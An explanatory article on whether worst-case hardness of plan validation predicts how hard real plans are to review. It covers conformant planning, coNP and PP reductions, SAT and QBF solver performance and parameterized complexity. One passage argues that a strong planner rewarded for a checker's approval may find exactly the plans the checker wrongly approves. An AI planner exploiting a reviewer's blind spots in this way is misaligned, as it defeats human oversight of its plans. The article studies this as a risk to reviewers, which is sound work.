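# Does the worst-case complexity of plan validation predict how hard real plans are to review?

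## What does it mean that checking a plan is hard?

Plan validation is the task of deciding whether a given plan reaches its goal. It is easier than planning, the task of finding a plan, when the starting situation is fully known and every action has one predictable result, because a computer can step through the plan once and check whether it ends at the goal. If part of the starting situation is unknown, the plan has to work from every possible starting situation, and theorists have shown that deciding whether it does is intractable in the worst case. Computing the plan's exact probability of success is, as far as anyone knows, even harder.

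Those theorems concern the hardest inputs. The plans people review in practice may be nothing like those inputs, although a capable planner that has some reason to produce hard plans may produce exactly that kind.

Here, the planner is the person or program that produces a plan. A checker is a procedure that decides whether a plan meets its goal in a given model of the world. The reviewer is whoever decides whether to carry out the plan, with or without a checker's help.

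### States, actions and plans

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2009) sets out a model small enough to work through by hand. A state assigns true or false to each fact on a fixed list. An action may have preconditions, which must hold before it can be performed, and it has conditional effects of the form "if C holds, L becomes true". If C does not hold, the effect does nothing. A plan is a finite sequence of actions.

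The planner's knowledge of the initial state is a list of constraints, such as "the object is at l1 or at l2". Any state that satisfies all the constraints is a possible initial state. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible initial state without any observations. Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, describe such plans as ones that "will work in every foreseeable case", and contrast them with branching plans, whose later steps depend on sensor readings.

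Purely conformant problems are rare in practice, as Palacios and Geffner concede. They matter because they are a special case of problems with sensing, so any difficulty they pose also arises in that wider class.

### A check by hand

Palacios and Geffner's example has one object, three locations and one hand. The action pick(l) picks the object up if the hand is empty and the object is at l. If the hand is full, the same action puts the object down at l. The action drop(l) puts a held object down at l and does nothing if the hand is empty. At the start, the hand is empty and the object is at l1 or l2, but which one is unknown. The goal is to have the object at l3.

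Consider a four-step plan and a shorter one that leaves out the first drop. The table follows the object through both.

| Plan | Action | Object began at l1 | Object began at l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | pick(l1) | in hand | at l2 |
| | drop(l3) | at l3 | at l2 |
| | pick(l2) | at l3 | in hand |
| | drop(l3) | at l3 | at l3 |
| Three steps | pick(l1) | in hand | at l2 |
| | pick(l2) | at l2 | in hand |
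| | drop(l3) | at l2 | at l3 |

The four-step plan ends at l3 in both columns, so it is a conformant plan. The three-step plan is invalid because it fails in one column. It works if the object began at l2, but if the object began at l1, the second pick puts it down in the wrong place and the hand is empty at the final drop.

This check took two simulations, one for each possible initial state. Each independent yes-or-no fact that is unknown at the start doubles the number of simulations, so twenty such facts require about a million and a hundred require about $10^{30}$. A machine that ran a billion simulations a second would need about forty trillion years to check a plan with a hundred unknown facts.

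A large number of initial states does not by itself make a plan hard to check. Palacios and Geffner give a problem in which at least one of the facts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is true, but we don't know which, and each action $a_i$ achieves the goal if $x_i$ is true. The number of possible initial states is exponential in $m$. Yet the plan that performs every action in turn obviously works, because some $x_i$ is true and the matching $a_i$ achieves the goal. This short argument covers every initial state at once. The difficulty of checking plans in general therefore depends on whether every plan has such an argument, which is a question for complexity theory.

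### Polynomial time, NP, coNP and PP

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Worst-case complexity measures this growth for the hardest input of each size. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time on inputs of size $n$ is at most some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial growth and exponential growth, such as $2^n$, to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

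NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one is quick. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

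For problems in the class coNP, every "no" answer instead has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Plan validation is in coNP, at least when actions are deterministic and it is easy to check whether a state is a possible initial state. One initial state from which the plan fails is enough to prove it invalid, because anyone can replay the plan from that state. But nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for every valid plan.

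PP is the class of problems that require deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases succeed. A single case cannot settle the answer either way. Finding one state in which a plan fails shows that the plan is not certain to work, but not whether it works nine times in ten.

Theorists show that a problem is hard for one of these classes by translating other problems into it. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, gives the usual definition of a translation from problem X to problem Y: a function, computable in polynomial time, that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Any efficient method for Y then yields one for X. A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP translates into it, and PP-hard if every problem in PP does. A problem that is hard for a class and also belongs to it is complete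 for that class.

### One construction for both results

One family of plans can show both kinds of hardness. A 3-SAT formula over $n$ variables is made up of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies such a formula is NP-complete, so deciding whether no assignment satisfies it is coNP-complete.

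We can turn the formula into a planning problem. Initially, the assignment to the $n$ variables is unknown, and one further fact, "refuted", is false. Each clause has an action with one conditional effect, which makes "refuted" true if all three literals of the clause are false. No action changes any variable or makes "refuted" false again. The goal is "refuted", and the plan runs every action once, in any order.

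From a given assignment, this plan reaches its goal exactly when at least one clause is false, meaning that the assignment doesn't satisfy the formula. The plan is valid if it reaches the goal from every assignment, so it is valid exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Writing out the actions takes no longer than copying the formula, so a fast plan checker would also be a fast test for unsatisfiability. Plan validation is therefore coNP-hard.

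In a small example with three variables, there are eight possible assignments, each of which is an initial state. There are also eight ways to put negations into a clause on those variables, and each resulting clause is false under exactly one assignment. A plan with one action for each clause is valid, because every assignment triggers one of the actions. If any one action is removed, the plan fails from exactly one of the eight initial states. With 300 variables and a thousand clauses, the plan is only a thousand lines long and each line is trivial to understand, but there are about $10^{90}$ initial states, and the plan may fail from just one of them.

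This argument rests on a general fact of logic, which Palacios and Geffner also use in a footnote that they credit to Pierre Marquis: a formula is contradictory exactly when its negation, a list of the ways in which a clause can fail, is always true. They also point out that checking conformant plans stays hard even when the plans are short. The construction shows why, since its plan has one action per clause and the difficulty comes entirely from the number of starting points. This differs from the difficulty of finding a conformant plan. Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether one exists is EXPSPACE-complete, a far higher class, in a setting where their bound on the length of a plan with $n$ facts is as large as $2^{2^n}$ steps.

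For the second result, suppose that all $2^n$ assignments are equally likely. The plan's probability of success is then the share of assignments that falsify the formula:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = 1 - \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

Computing this number exactly means counting satisfying assignments. Deciding whether the probability exceeds a stated bar is PP-hard, provided that the bar is part of the input. The proof starts from the typical PP problem of deciding whether a logical circuit with $k$ input bits outputs "yes" on more than half of its $2^k$ possible inputs. A standard translation turns any such circuit into three-literal clauses by adding $h$ helper variables, one for each intermediate result. The inputs determine the values of the helpers, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same while the total number of assignments grows to $2^{k+h}$. The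 circuit therefore outputs "yes" on more than half of its inputs exactly when the plan's chance of success is below $1 - 2^{-(h+1)}$.

The hardness depends on that threshold being extremely close to 1. If every clause has three literals and the threshold stays at one half, a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem. The difficulty lies in distinguishing two probabilities that differ by one state in $2^{k+h}$.

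If we could quickly tell whether the count passes any chosen threshold, we could also find the exact count quickly, since about $n$ such questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes Toda's theorem that the whole polynomial-time hierarchy, a series of problem classes that alternate "there is" with "for all", reduces to counting. Rintanen places the search for a short plan that covers all contingencies on the second level of this hierarchy. Anyone who could compute exact success probabilities quickly could therefore find such plans quickly, as well as check them.

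### What worst-case hardness rules out

If P and NP are different, no polynomial-time checker gives the right answer for every plan. Every polynomial-time checker misjudges or leaves undecided infinitely many plans, of ever larger sizes. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers in a table, and the repaired checker would still run in polynomial time and would always be right, contrary to the theorem.

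A fast checker can still be useful if it errs in only one direction. A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan, though it may reject valid ones. A complete checker accepts every valid plan. Palacios and Geffner discuss a fast, sound method, due to Baral and Son, that records each fact as true, false or unknown but doesn't record connections between unknown facts. Suppose that p or q holds at the start, the goal is q, and the plan is a single action that makes q true if p is true. The plan is valid because q either already holds or becomes true through the action. The method rejects it because it records both p and q as unknown, without recording that at least one of them is true. Unless P equals NP, every fast, sound checker for the full problem must reject some valid plans.

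The theorem supplies one family of hard inputs, the translated formulas, and a plan for restocking a warehouse need not contain anything like them. Measures such as conformant width, the number of separate initial uncertainties that bear jointly on one goal or precondition, are meant to identify plans that avoid this hardness. Worst-case hardness also does not determine how common hard plans are. That depends on who or what produces the plans, and is the subject of average-case complexity. The PP result concerns exact comparisons, so it does not rule out a quick estimate of a success probability to within a percentage point.

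Finally, the theorem describes how running time grows with input size, but it does not give the running time at any fixed size. Aaronson notes that an algorithm with running time $1.00000001^n$ is exponential, yet in practice it would be far faster than a polynomial one that took $n^{10000}$ steps. He adds that such cases have been rare enough for theorists to feel comfortable equating "polynomial" with "practical". That rarity is an observation about the algorithms people have found so far, and no theorem guarantees it.

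### P versus NP at the end of 2026

All of this depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which remained unproven as of early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses the recent results on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations and reports no solution of P versus NP. A day earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader commented that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months.

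The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The method also counts the satisfying assignments, so both the validity of the clause-checking plans and their exact probability of success can be computed in less than exponential time. This bound is compatible with P ≠ NP and has no practical effect at present. An asymptotic result can imply very little about inputs of ordinary size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every case when there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

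In November the same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. They showed that no polynomial-size circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix that is as hard to compute as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Fortnow explains that the proof does not carry over to ordinary programs because they can do more than add and multiply. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the October refutation and raised it a point after the November proof.

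If P equaled NP, coNP would also equal P, and conformant plans could be checked in polynomial time. Computing a plan's exact probability of success might still be intractable, because nobody has shown that P = NP would make counting problems easy.

### Two readings of the theorems

On one view, these results have little to do with the reviewing that people will actually do. Fortnow allows that, even if P ≠ NP, neural networks and SAT solvers, which look for satisfying assignments or show that there are none, may handle the cases that matter to people perfectly well. In a tutorial, Rintanen explains that real planning and scheduling are often feasible because the plans tend to be of modest length, good heuristics exist, and some workable plan is often trivial to find if resources are unlimited. People who hold this view expect realistic plans to have structure that a checker can exploit. Where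 an exact answer is infeasible, they would run the plan on a sample of possible starting points and accept an estimate. They regard the clause-checking plan as a mathematical construction that no one would submit for approval.

The opposing view is that the worst case matters in practice, because a strong planner may find exactly the plans that its checker cannot handle. A planner searches for plans and keeps those that pass, rather than drawing at random from the plans that realistic problems allow. If a checker wrongly approves certain plans, a search that rewards approval may find them even if nobody intended it to, and a stronger search can find rarer mistakes. On this view, a checker's good record on past plans is weak evidence about the next one, because the planner that produced the past plans may have been weaker or may not have been rewarded for the checker's approval.

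## How well do solvers cope with problems that theory calls hard?

A conformant plan is invalid if it fails from just one initial state, so a checker can search for such a state instead of simulating every possible one. This search is a satisfiability (SAT) problem. SAT solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables but fail on some with only a few hundred.

### Turning a plan check into a formula

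The translation gives each fact one variable for the initial state and another for the state after each step. Some clauses encode the constraints on the initial state. Others encode what each action changes, under what conditions, and that everything else stays the same. A final clause encodes that the plan fails, meaning that some goal fact is false at the end or some action's precondition is false when the action is to be applied.

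An assignment that satisfies all these clauses describes a complete failed run from some initial state. If no such assignment exists, the plan is valid. The formula stays fairly small because the plan is fixed. With 100 facts and 50 steps, it has 5,100 variables, however many initial states there are.

The three-step plan from the robot example, pick(l1), pick(l2), drop(l3), makes a convenient test. Let $a$ mean that the object began at l1, $b$ that it began at l2, and $h$ that the hand is full after the first step. Once we assume that the plan fails and fill in everything that follows directly, five clauses remain:

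1. $a \lor b$: the object began at l1 or l2.
2. $\lnot a \lor \lnot b$: it did not begin at both.
3. $\lnot a \lor h$: if it began at l1, the first step picked it up.
4. $a \lor \lnot h$: if it did not begin at l1, the hand is still empty after the first step.
5. $\lnot b \lor h$: if it began at l2, the hand was already full at the second step. Otherwise that step would have picked the object up and the plan would have succeeded.

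### How clause learning works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which extends a backtracking search that Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland developed in the early 1960s. A run on the five clauses above might go as follows.

The solver first makes a decision by picking a variable, say $b$, and tentatively setting it to true. It then propagates, which means that whenever all but one of the literals in a clause are false, it sets the remaining one to true. With $b$ true, clause 2 forces $a$ to be false and clause 5 forces $h$ to be true. Both literals in clause 4 are now false, which is a conflict.

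Next, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict. Clause 4 failed partly because $h$ was true, and clause 5 had forced $h$ to be true. Together, clauses 4 and 5 imply $a \lor \lnot b$, because the rest of clause 4 must hold if $h$ is true and the rest of clause 5 must hold if $h$ is false. This step, called resolution, combines two clauses that disagree on one variable and drops that variable. Resolving $a \lor \lnot b$ with clause 2, which had forced $a$ to be false, leaves just $\lnot b$. The solver adds this as a sixth clause, which means that the object did not begin at l2 in any failed run.

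The solver then jumps back to the point before the guess. The learned clause makes $b$ false, clause 1 makes $a$ true, and clause 3 makes $h$ true. All the clauses hold, and the assignment describes the failure found by hand simulation, in which the object began at l1.

The solver checks the valid four-step plan without guessing. If the object does not end at l3, propagation shows that it began at neither l1 nor l2. This contradicts the first clause, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

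In a large formula, a solver may have made hundreds of guesses before it meets a conflict. It can jump back past all the recent guesses that played no part in it, and the learned clause keeps it from repeating the mistake elsewhere in the search. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, a blog post written with much help from the complexity theorist Paul Beame, gives two more reasons why these solvers are fast. They choose the next variable according to where recent conflicts occurred, and they store clauses so that propagation takes very little computation.

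A reviewer doesn't have to trust the solver. If the solver reports a failing initial state, anyone can replay the plan from there. If it reports that no such state exists, it can output a proof, typically a record of the clauses it learned. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, note that a small, formally verified program can check such a proof independently. The proof may be extremely long, though, so this doesn't provide the short proofs of validity that nobody has found.

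### The record in competitions

The SAT Competition has tested solvers on a common set of formulas since 2002. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main track that year had 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of them, or 82 per cent. The best parallel solver, MallobSat, solved 337 in at most 1,000 seconds each. The organisers did not know the answers for 62 of the formulas beforehand.

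In the main track, an unsatisfiable formula, the kind that corresponds to a valid plan, counted as solved only if a proof checker confirmed the result within 45,000 seconds. AE-Kissat-MAB solved the most satisfiable formulas (173), and CaDiCaL-SC2025 solved the most unsatisfiable ones (161). The organisers had known of 169 satisfiable and 169 unsatisfiable formulas. Some runs crashed because huge formulas or proofs exhausted the memory.

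Instances in the 2020 to 2025 competitions range from a few hundred variables to 50 million, according to *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026). In *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of 31,024 competition instances has a median of about 13,000 variables and 119,000 clauses. A plan check with 5,100 variables would be smaller than the median instance.

*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, gives the leading results of that year's SAT Competition. The main-track winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276 instances on one core in up to 5,000 seconds each. MallobSat's successor, mallob-quick, solved 300 on 32 cores in up to 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores in up to 200 seconds each. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers planned to use between 300 and 600 instances, so the main-track winner may have solved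 anywhere from 46 to 92 per cent of them. If all three tracks used the same instances, allowing 32 times as much computing on 800 cores as on one core led to only 25 more being solved. This would be expected if the unsolved formulas were far harder than the solved ones, with few of intermediate difficulty.

Unlike the results of earlier contests, the 2025 results don't separate industrial formulas from crafted, random or cryptographic ones. They therefore give no success rate for the industrial formulas, which probably resemble ordinary plan checks most closely.

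Solvers are still improving. In a talk, Biere (2024) showed that the 2017 winner solved 237 of the instances from 2022, while a 2021 solver solved 284. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes solvers that an AI system developed using only the 2024 instances. These solvers beat the top two entrants of 2025 on that year's instances. The SAT Competition (2025) organisers write that solvers now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago.

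### Short formulas that defeat clause learning

Some failures have a mathematical explanation. Each learned clause comes from a chain of resolution steps, like the two steps that produced $\lnot b$ above. When a solver shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, its run therefore contains a resolution proof and can't be much shorter than that proof. If a formula's shortest resolution proof is exponentially long, clause learning takes exponential time on it, however well the solver chooses its guesses. This limit holds even if P equals NP, because it applies only to this method of reasoning.

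The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that $n+1$ pigeons can't occupy $n$ holes without sharing. It can arise in a plan check. Suppose 21 crates stand in 20 bays, we don't know which crate is where, and the goal is to identify two crates in the same bay. The plan has $20 \times 210 = 4{,}200$ actions, one for each bay and each pair of crates. Each action records a match if both crates are in that bay. The plan is plainly valid because there are more crates than bays.

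The formula for its failure has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a crate with a bay. 21 of its clauses require each crate to be in some bay, and 4,200 prevent two crates from sharing one. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs for formulas of this kind grow exponentially with the number of holes, which here are the bays.

This happens because resolution can't count directly. A clause can express that one of certain crates is in one of certain bays, but no single clause can express that 20 bays hold at most 20 crates if no two crates share a bay. The proof has to reach that conclusion by ruling out a vast number of partial arrangements. These are mostly copies of one another with the crates or bays renamed, but an ordinary solver has to rule out each copy separately. Lipton reports that Beame sees such symmetry as one known cause of solver failure.

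Parity constraints, which require an odd or even number of certain variables to be true, cause similar trouble. Green and colleagues explain that clause learning may need exponentially long proofs to show that a set of these constraints is contradictory. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, does this in polynomial time but can't handle other kinds of constraint.

A solver can avoid these failures by using a different kind of reasoning. The 2026 main-track winner combines an ordinary solver with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries and adds clauses to exclude redundant copies. Green and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of competition formulas. They gave the agent 80 per cent of each family and tested its solver on the rest. One of these solvers recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows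 by counting that the board has too few rows.

They compared the specialised solvers with the best of four recent competition winners for each family. The specialised solvers were faster on 121 of the 189 families, by a factor of about 12 on average, or 5 including the time to check the answers. On one family of parity formulas, the factor was about 323,000. Each specialised solver cost $37 on average to produce.

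Two of their failures are relevant to reviewing plans. On the purdom-instances family, the specialised solver was 917 times faster than its rival at producing an answer but more than three times slower once checking was included, because it used a fast method of writing proofs that were slow to check. On a family of graph-colouring formulas, the specialised solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general one. The test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and the agent had seen no such formula when it wrote the program. A change that doesn't affect a formula's meaning can therefore determine whether a solver succeeds.

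### Small formulas harder than huge ones

Random formulas, by contrast, are hard because they have no pattern to exploit. To make one, a researcher picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Almost all such formulas are satisfiable when they have fewer than about 4.3 clauses per variable, and almost none are when they have more. The formulas near this threshold are the hardest to solve in practice. In 1988, Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that random formulas with somewhat more clauses per variable than this almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

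Random formulas with fewer clauses can be quite easy. Lipton mentions a method called survey propagation that handles more than a million randomly generated clauses, but it searches for a satisfying assignment and can't show that none exists. A checker that relied on this method could find flaws in plans but couldn't establish that a plan is valid.

Industrial formulas often have far more variables, but most of them are intermediate results. In a formula that describes a circuit, for example, the inputs determine the value at every gate, so a few guesses may settle thousands of variables by propagation. Similarly, in a plan check, the initial state determines everything that happens later. If 20 facts are unknown at the start, there are at most about a million cases, even if the formula has a million variables. The total number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and researchers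 have proposed other measures, such as treewidth and backdoors.

Cryptography shows that a problem with few unknowns and a regular structure can still be too hard for SAT solvers. The encryption standard AES has a key of as few as 128 bits, and Lipton points out that its circuit is very structured, yet SAT solvers don't break it. Cipher designers make every output bit depend on every key bit in a complicated way, so a solver can deduce almost nothing until it has guessed most of the key. The resulting conflicts then involve most of those guesses, so each learned clause excludes only a tiny part of the search space.

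Tests on cryptographic formulas may also understate what a determined user could achieve. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026) compares solvers on 350 satisfiable instances based on five ciphers and two kinds of random quadratic equations. Xorcle, a solver with built-in parity reasoning, did best overall. But the authors didn't try to improve the encodings, and they expect a real attacker would adapt the encoding and the solver's settings to each other.

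### Steps that stand for other steps

One SAT question is enough to check a conformant plan because every detail is fixed. But people often leave details open. They may write the step "move the crate to bay 7" without specifying how, assuming that some suitable sequence of actions will always be available.

Planning researchers call such a step a meta-operator. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) count a proposed step as a meta-operator if, from every reachable state in which its precondition holds, some sequence of ordinary actions leads to exactly the state the step is supposed to produce. The sequence may differ from state to state.

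A counterexample is now much harder to confirm. To refute a conformant plan, one only has to name an initial state and replay the plan. To refute a meta-operator, one has to name a state and show that no sequence of actions works from there, which may itself require a long search. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that verifying a meta-operator is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the cost of reaching the state and the cost of the replacement sequence are both polynomially bounded, the problem is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that contains questions of the form "for every $x$, is there a $y$?"

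The proof starts with the question of whether, for every setting of the variables $x_i$, some setting of the variables $y_j$ makes a logical formula $\varphi$ true. In the corresponding planning problem, a first group of actions can set the $x_i$ in any way. The proposed step marks every clause of $\varphi$ as satisfied. Ordinary actions can do this within the cost limit only by choosing values for the $y_j$ and then using a true literal in each clause to mark it. The proposed step is therefore a meta-operator exactly when, for every setting of the $x_i$, some setting of the $y_j$ makes $\varphi$ true.

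No polynomial-time translation turns this problem into a single SAT question unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. It calls for a QBF solver, which handles formulas that contain "for all" as well as "there is". Many QBF solvers use SAT solvers internally. To verify a meta-operator, for instance, one SAT solver could generate a state in which the step might fail, and another could search for a sequence of actions that works from that state. If the search finds one, the program excludes every state from which that sequence works and generates another candidate. The step is valid if no candidate states remain and invalid if no sequence works from one of them. This may take a few rounds or exponentially many.

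### How QBF solvers compare

*The QBF Gallery 2026* (Peyrer and Pulina, 2026) describes the results of the latest evaluation of QBF solvers, held in 2026. The table compares the evaluation's two main tracks for ordinary QBF with the SAT Competition of 2025. The formulas were lists of clauses in one track and circuits in the other.

| | SAT 2025, main track | QBF 2026, clauses | QBF 2026, circuits |
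|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 400 | 306 | 376 |
| Time limit | 5,000 s | 900 s | 900 s |
| Solved by the winner | 327 (82%) | 154 (50%) | 222 (59%) |
| Solved by at least one qualified solver | not given | 188 (61%) | 297 (79%) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the time limits and the rules for choosing instances differ. Peyrer and Pulina excluded any newly submitted formula that every solver had solved in a preliminary test. Still, QBF solvers seem less dependable. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 gigabytes made little difference to the results.

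Solvers have a mixed record on the formulas most relevant to meta-operators, which are those that switch only once between "for all" and "there is". In the preliminary test, at least one solver settled each of the 66 formulas in Pasp2QBF, a family about probabilistic reasoning. Another single-switch family describes differences between configurable products, from bicycles to the Linux kernel. When the organisers presented 20 of these formulas as circuits, 14 remained unsolved.

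Size was also a poor guide in the clause track, where Peyrer and Pulina found no strong correlation between difficulty and the number of variables, clauses or switches. Solvers struggled most with a family of pattern-finding formulas that was unremarkable in all three. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell from these counts how long a check would take.

Some solvers also gave wrong answers. On one formula about the game Connect Four, thirteen solver configurations reported "satisfiable" and six reported "unsatisfiable". The organisers disqualified the six after obtaining a certificate that proved the thirteen right, and later disqualified a seventh for a different error. The disqualified configurations included the four with the best scores in the clause track. According to the developers of most of these programs, the fault was in one build of a preprocessor, a tool that simplifies formulas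 before the main search. Disagreement between solvers exposed the error, but a reviewer who runs a single solver without a certificate has no second answer to compare.

### Do we hear only about the successes?

At a 2009 workshop, Edmund Clarke, a Turing Award winner who worked on hardware verification, and others said that SAT solvers easily handle all the instances that arise naturally in practice. Lipton doubted this. Beame also advised skepticism, complaining that solvers sometimes fail and nobody understands why.

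Competitions largely avoid the bias that arises when people publish their successes and leave out their failures, because organisers count every unsolved instance. If anything, their choice of instances makes solvers look worse than they are in everyday use. The QBF Gallery (2026) especially welcomed formulas from applications that had proved hard for solvers. PB26 (2026), a competition for solvers that work with linear inequalities over true-or-false variables, limited the number of easy instances. The success rates of 82 and 50 per cent therefore come from deliberately difficult collections, and the rate for plans that people actually submit could be much higher.

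But a competition can only include formulas that somebody bothered to write. Lipton relays Suresh Venkatasubramanian's suggestion that this involves a kind of natural selection, in which hardware designers revise a design that is too hard for the solver until the solver succeeds. In a comment on the post, Robert Harper suspected that solvers do well because people give them problems that could be solved in polynomial time with a bit more ingenuity.

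Later evidence supports the view that users adapt to their tools. Green and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how best to encode counting constraints, because the encoding strongly affects how long general-purpose solvers take. They also found that some systems avoid SAT altogether. The package installer Conda, for example, can use a faster solver designed for its own kind of problem.

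This objection shows that the solvers' record comes largely from people who wanted the check to succeed and were willing to change their designs or encodings for it. We can't assume the same success rate for plans whose author has no such aim. But the objection doesn't show that solvers would fail on ordinary plans. A designer who revises a circuit until a solver can verify it ends up with a verified circuit, and a planner could revise its plans in the same way.

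Another explanation for the solvers' good record relies less on selection. A commenter on Lipton's post argued that programmers usually have a simple reason for believing their program is correct, and that this reason covers only a few cases because people can't keep track of hundreds. A solver then has a short proof to find. Beame agreed in part, writing that people often find correct systems easy to verify and buggy ones difficult, though not always. If this explanation accounts for most of the solvers' success, that success should extend to plans that people devise and understand. The explanation gives less assurance about a plan that a program found by search, since the search may not have relied on any simple reason why the plan works.

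## What structure makes a hard kind of problem easy in practice?

Each independent fact that is unknown at the start doubles the number of simulations needed to check a plan, but extra steps only make each simulation longer. A plan with ten such facts needs 1,024 simulations, whether it has fifty steps or fifty thousand. Long plans with few unknowns are therefore easy to check, even though plan validation is coNP-hard.

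### Measuring difficulty with a second number

Parameterized complexity, a field that Rod Downey and Mike Fellows founded in the late 1980s, measures running time against the input's size $n$ and also against a parameter $k$, a number that describes some feature of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k)\cdot n^c,$$

where $f$ can be any computable function and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. Samer and Szeider (2021), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability*, contrast a running time of $2^k n^3$ with one of $n^k$. Both are polynomial once $k$ is fixed. But for $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the first comes to about $10^{12}$ steps and the second to $10^{30}$. A computer could finish the first in minutes, while the second is out of reach.

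A small parameter makes only some hard problems easy. Suppose that some pairs among $n$ machines interfere with each other, and we want to end all the interference by switching off $k$ machines. At least one machine in each interfering pair must be switched off, so we can pick a pair, try switching off each machine in turn, and repeat with the machines that remain. After $k$ rounds there are at most $2^k$ branches, and the search takes time proportional to $2^k n$. Now suppose we want to find $k$ machines that can all run together without interference. This problem is called independent set, and nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for it. If we swap the interfering and non-interfering pairs, it becomes $k$-clique, which asks for $k$ machines that all interfere with each other. Theorists call a problem W[1]-hard if independent set can be translated into it in a way that keeps the parameter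 small, and they take this as strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

A plan check can be hard in this way too. Suppose exactly $k$ of $n$ components are faulty at the start, but we don't know which. Each action tests one pair of components and raises an alarm if both are faulty, and the goal is to raise the alarm. A plan that runs a list of these tests fails exactly when some $k$ components have no tested pair among them. Deciding whether such a set exists is the independent set problem again. With ten faults among a thousand components, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ initial states. A small number of faults therefore helps a checker much less than a small number of unknown facts does.

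Some of the evidence for this kind of hardness has recently disappeared. Samer and Szeider pointed out that a fixed-parameter algorithm for independent set would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted by other means. This doesn't show that independent set is fixed-parameter tractable, because the hypothesis can be false even if no such algorithm exists.

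### Treewidth

Some parameters measure how the unknowns depend on one another. Dalcy (2024), in the blog post *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?*, gives the example of a chain of $n$ random variables in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it. If each has $m$ possible values, the probability of a given value of the last one is

$$P(x_n) = \sum_{x_1}\cdots\sum_{x_{n-1}} P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_{n-1}).$$

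Calculating this directly means going through every combination of values, and their number grows exponentially with $n$. But $x_1$ appears in only two of the factors, so we can deal with it first:

$$P(x_n) = \sum_{x_{n-1}} P(x_n \mid x_{n-1}) \cdots \sum_{x_2} P(x_3 \mid x_2) \sum_{x_1} P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_1).$$

The innermost sum takes $m$ multiplications for each of the $m$ values of $x_2$. The result is a table of $m$ numbers that don't depend on $x_1$, and we can then remove $x_2$ in the same way. The whole calculation takes about $nm^2$ multiplications. For a hundred two-valued variables, fewer than 400 multiplications replace a sum over about $10^{30}$ combinations.

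In a more tangled network, removing a variable leaves a table that covers all its remaining neighbours, which then count as neighbours of one another. The order of removal affects the size of these tables. Treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when we remove it, using the order that keeps this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, a ring has treewidth 2, and a square grid has treewidth equal to its side length.

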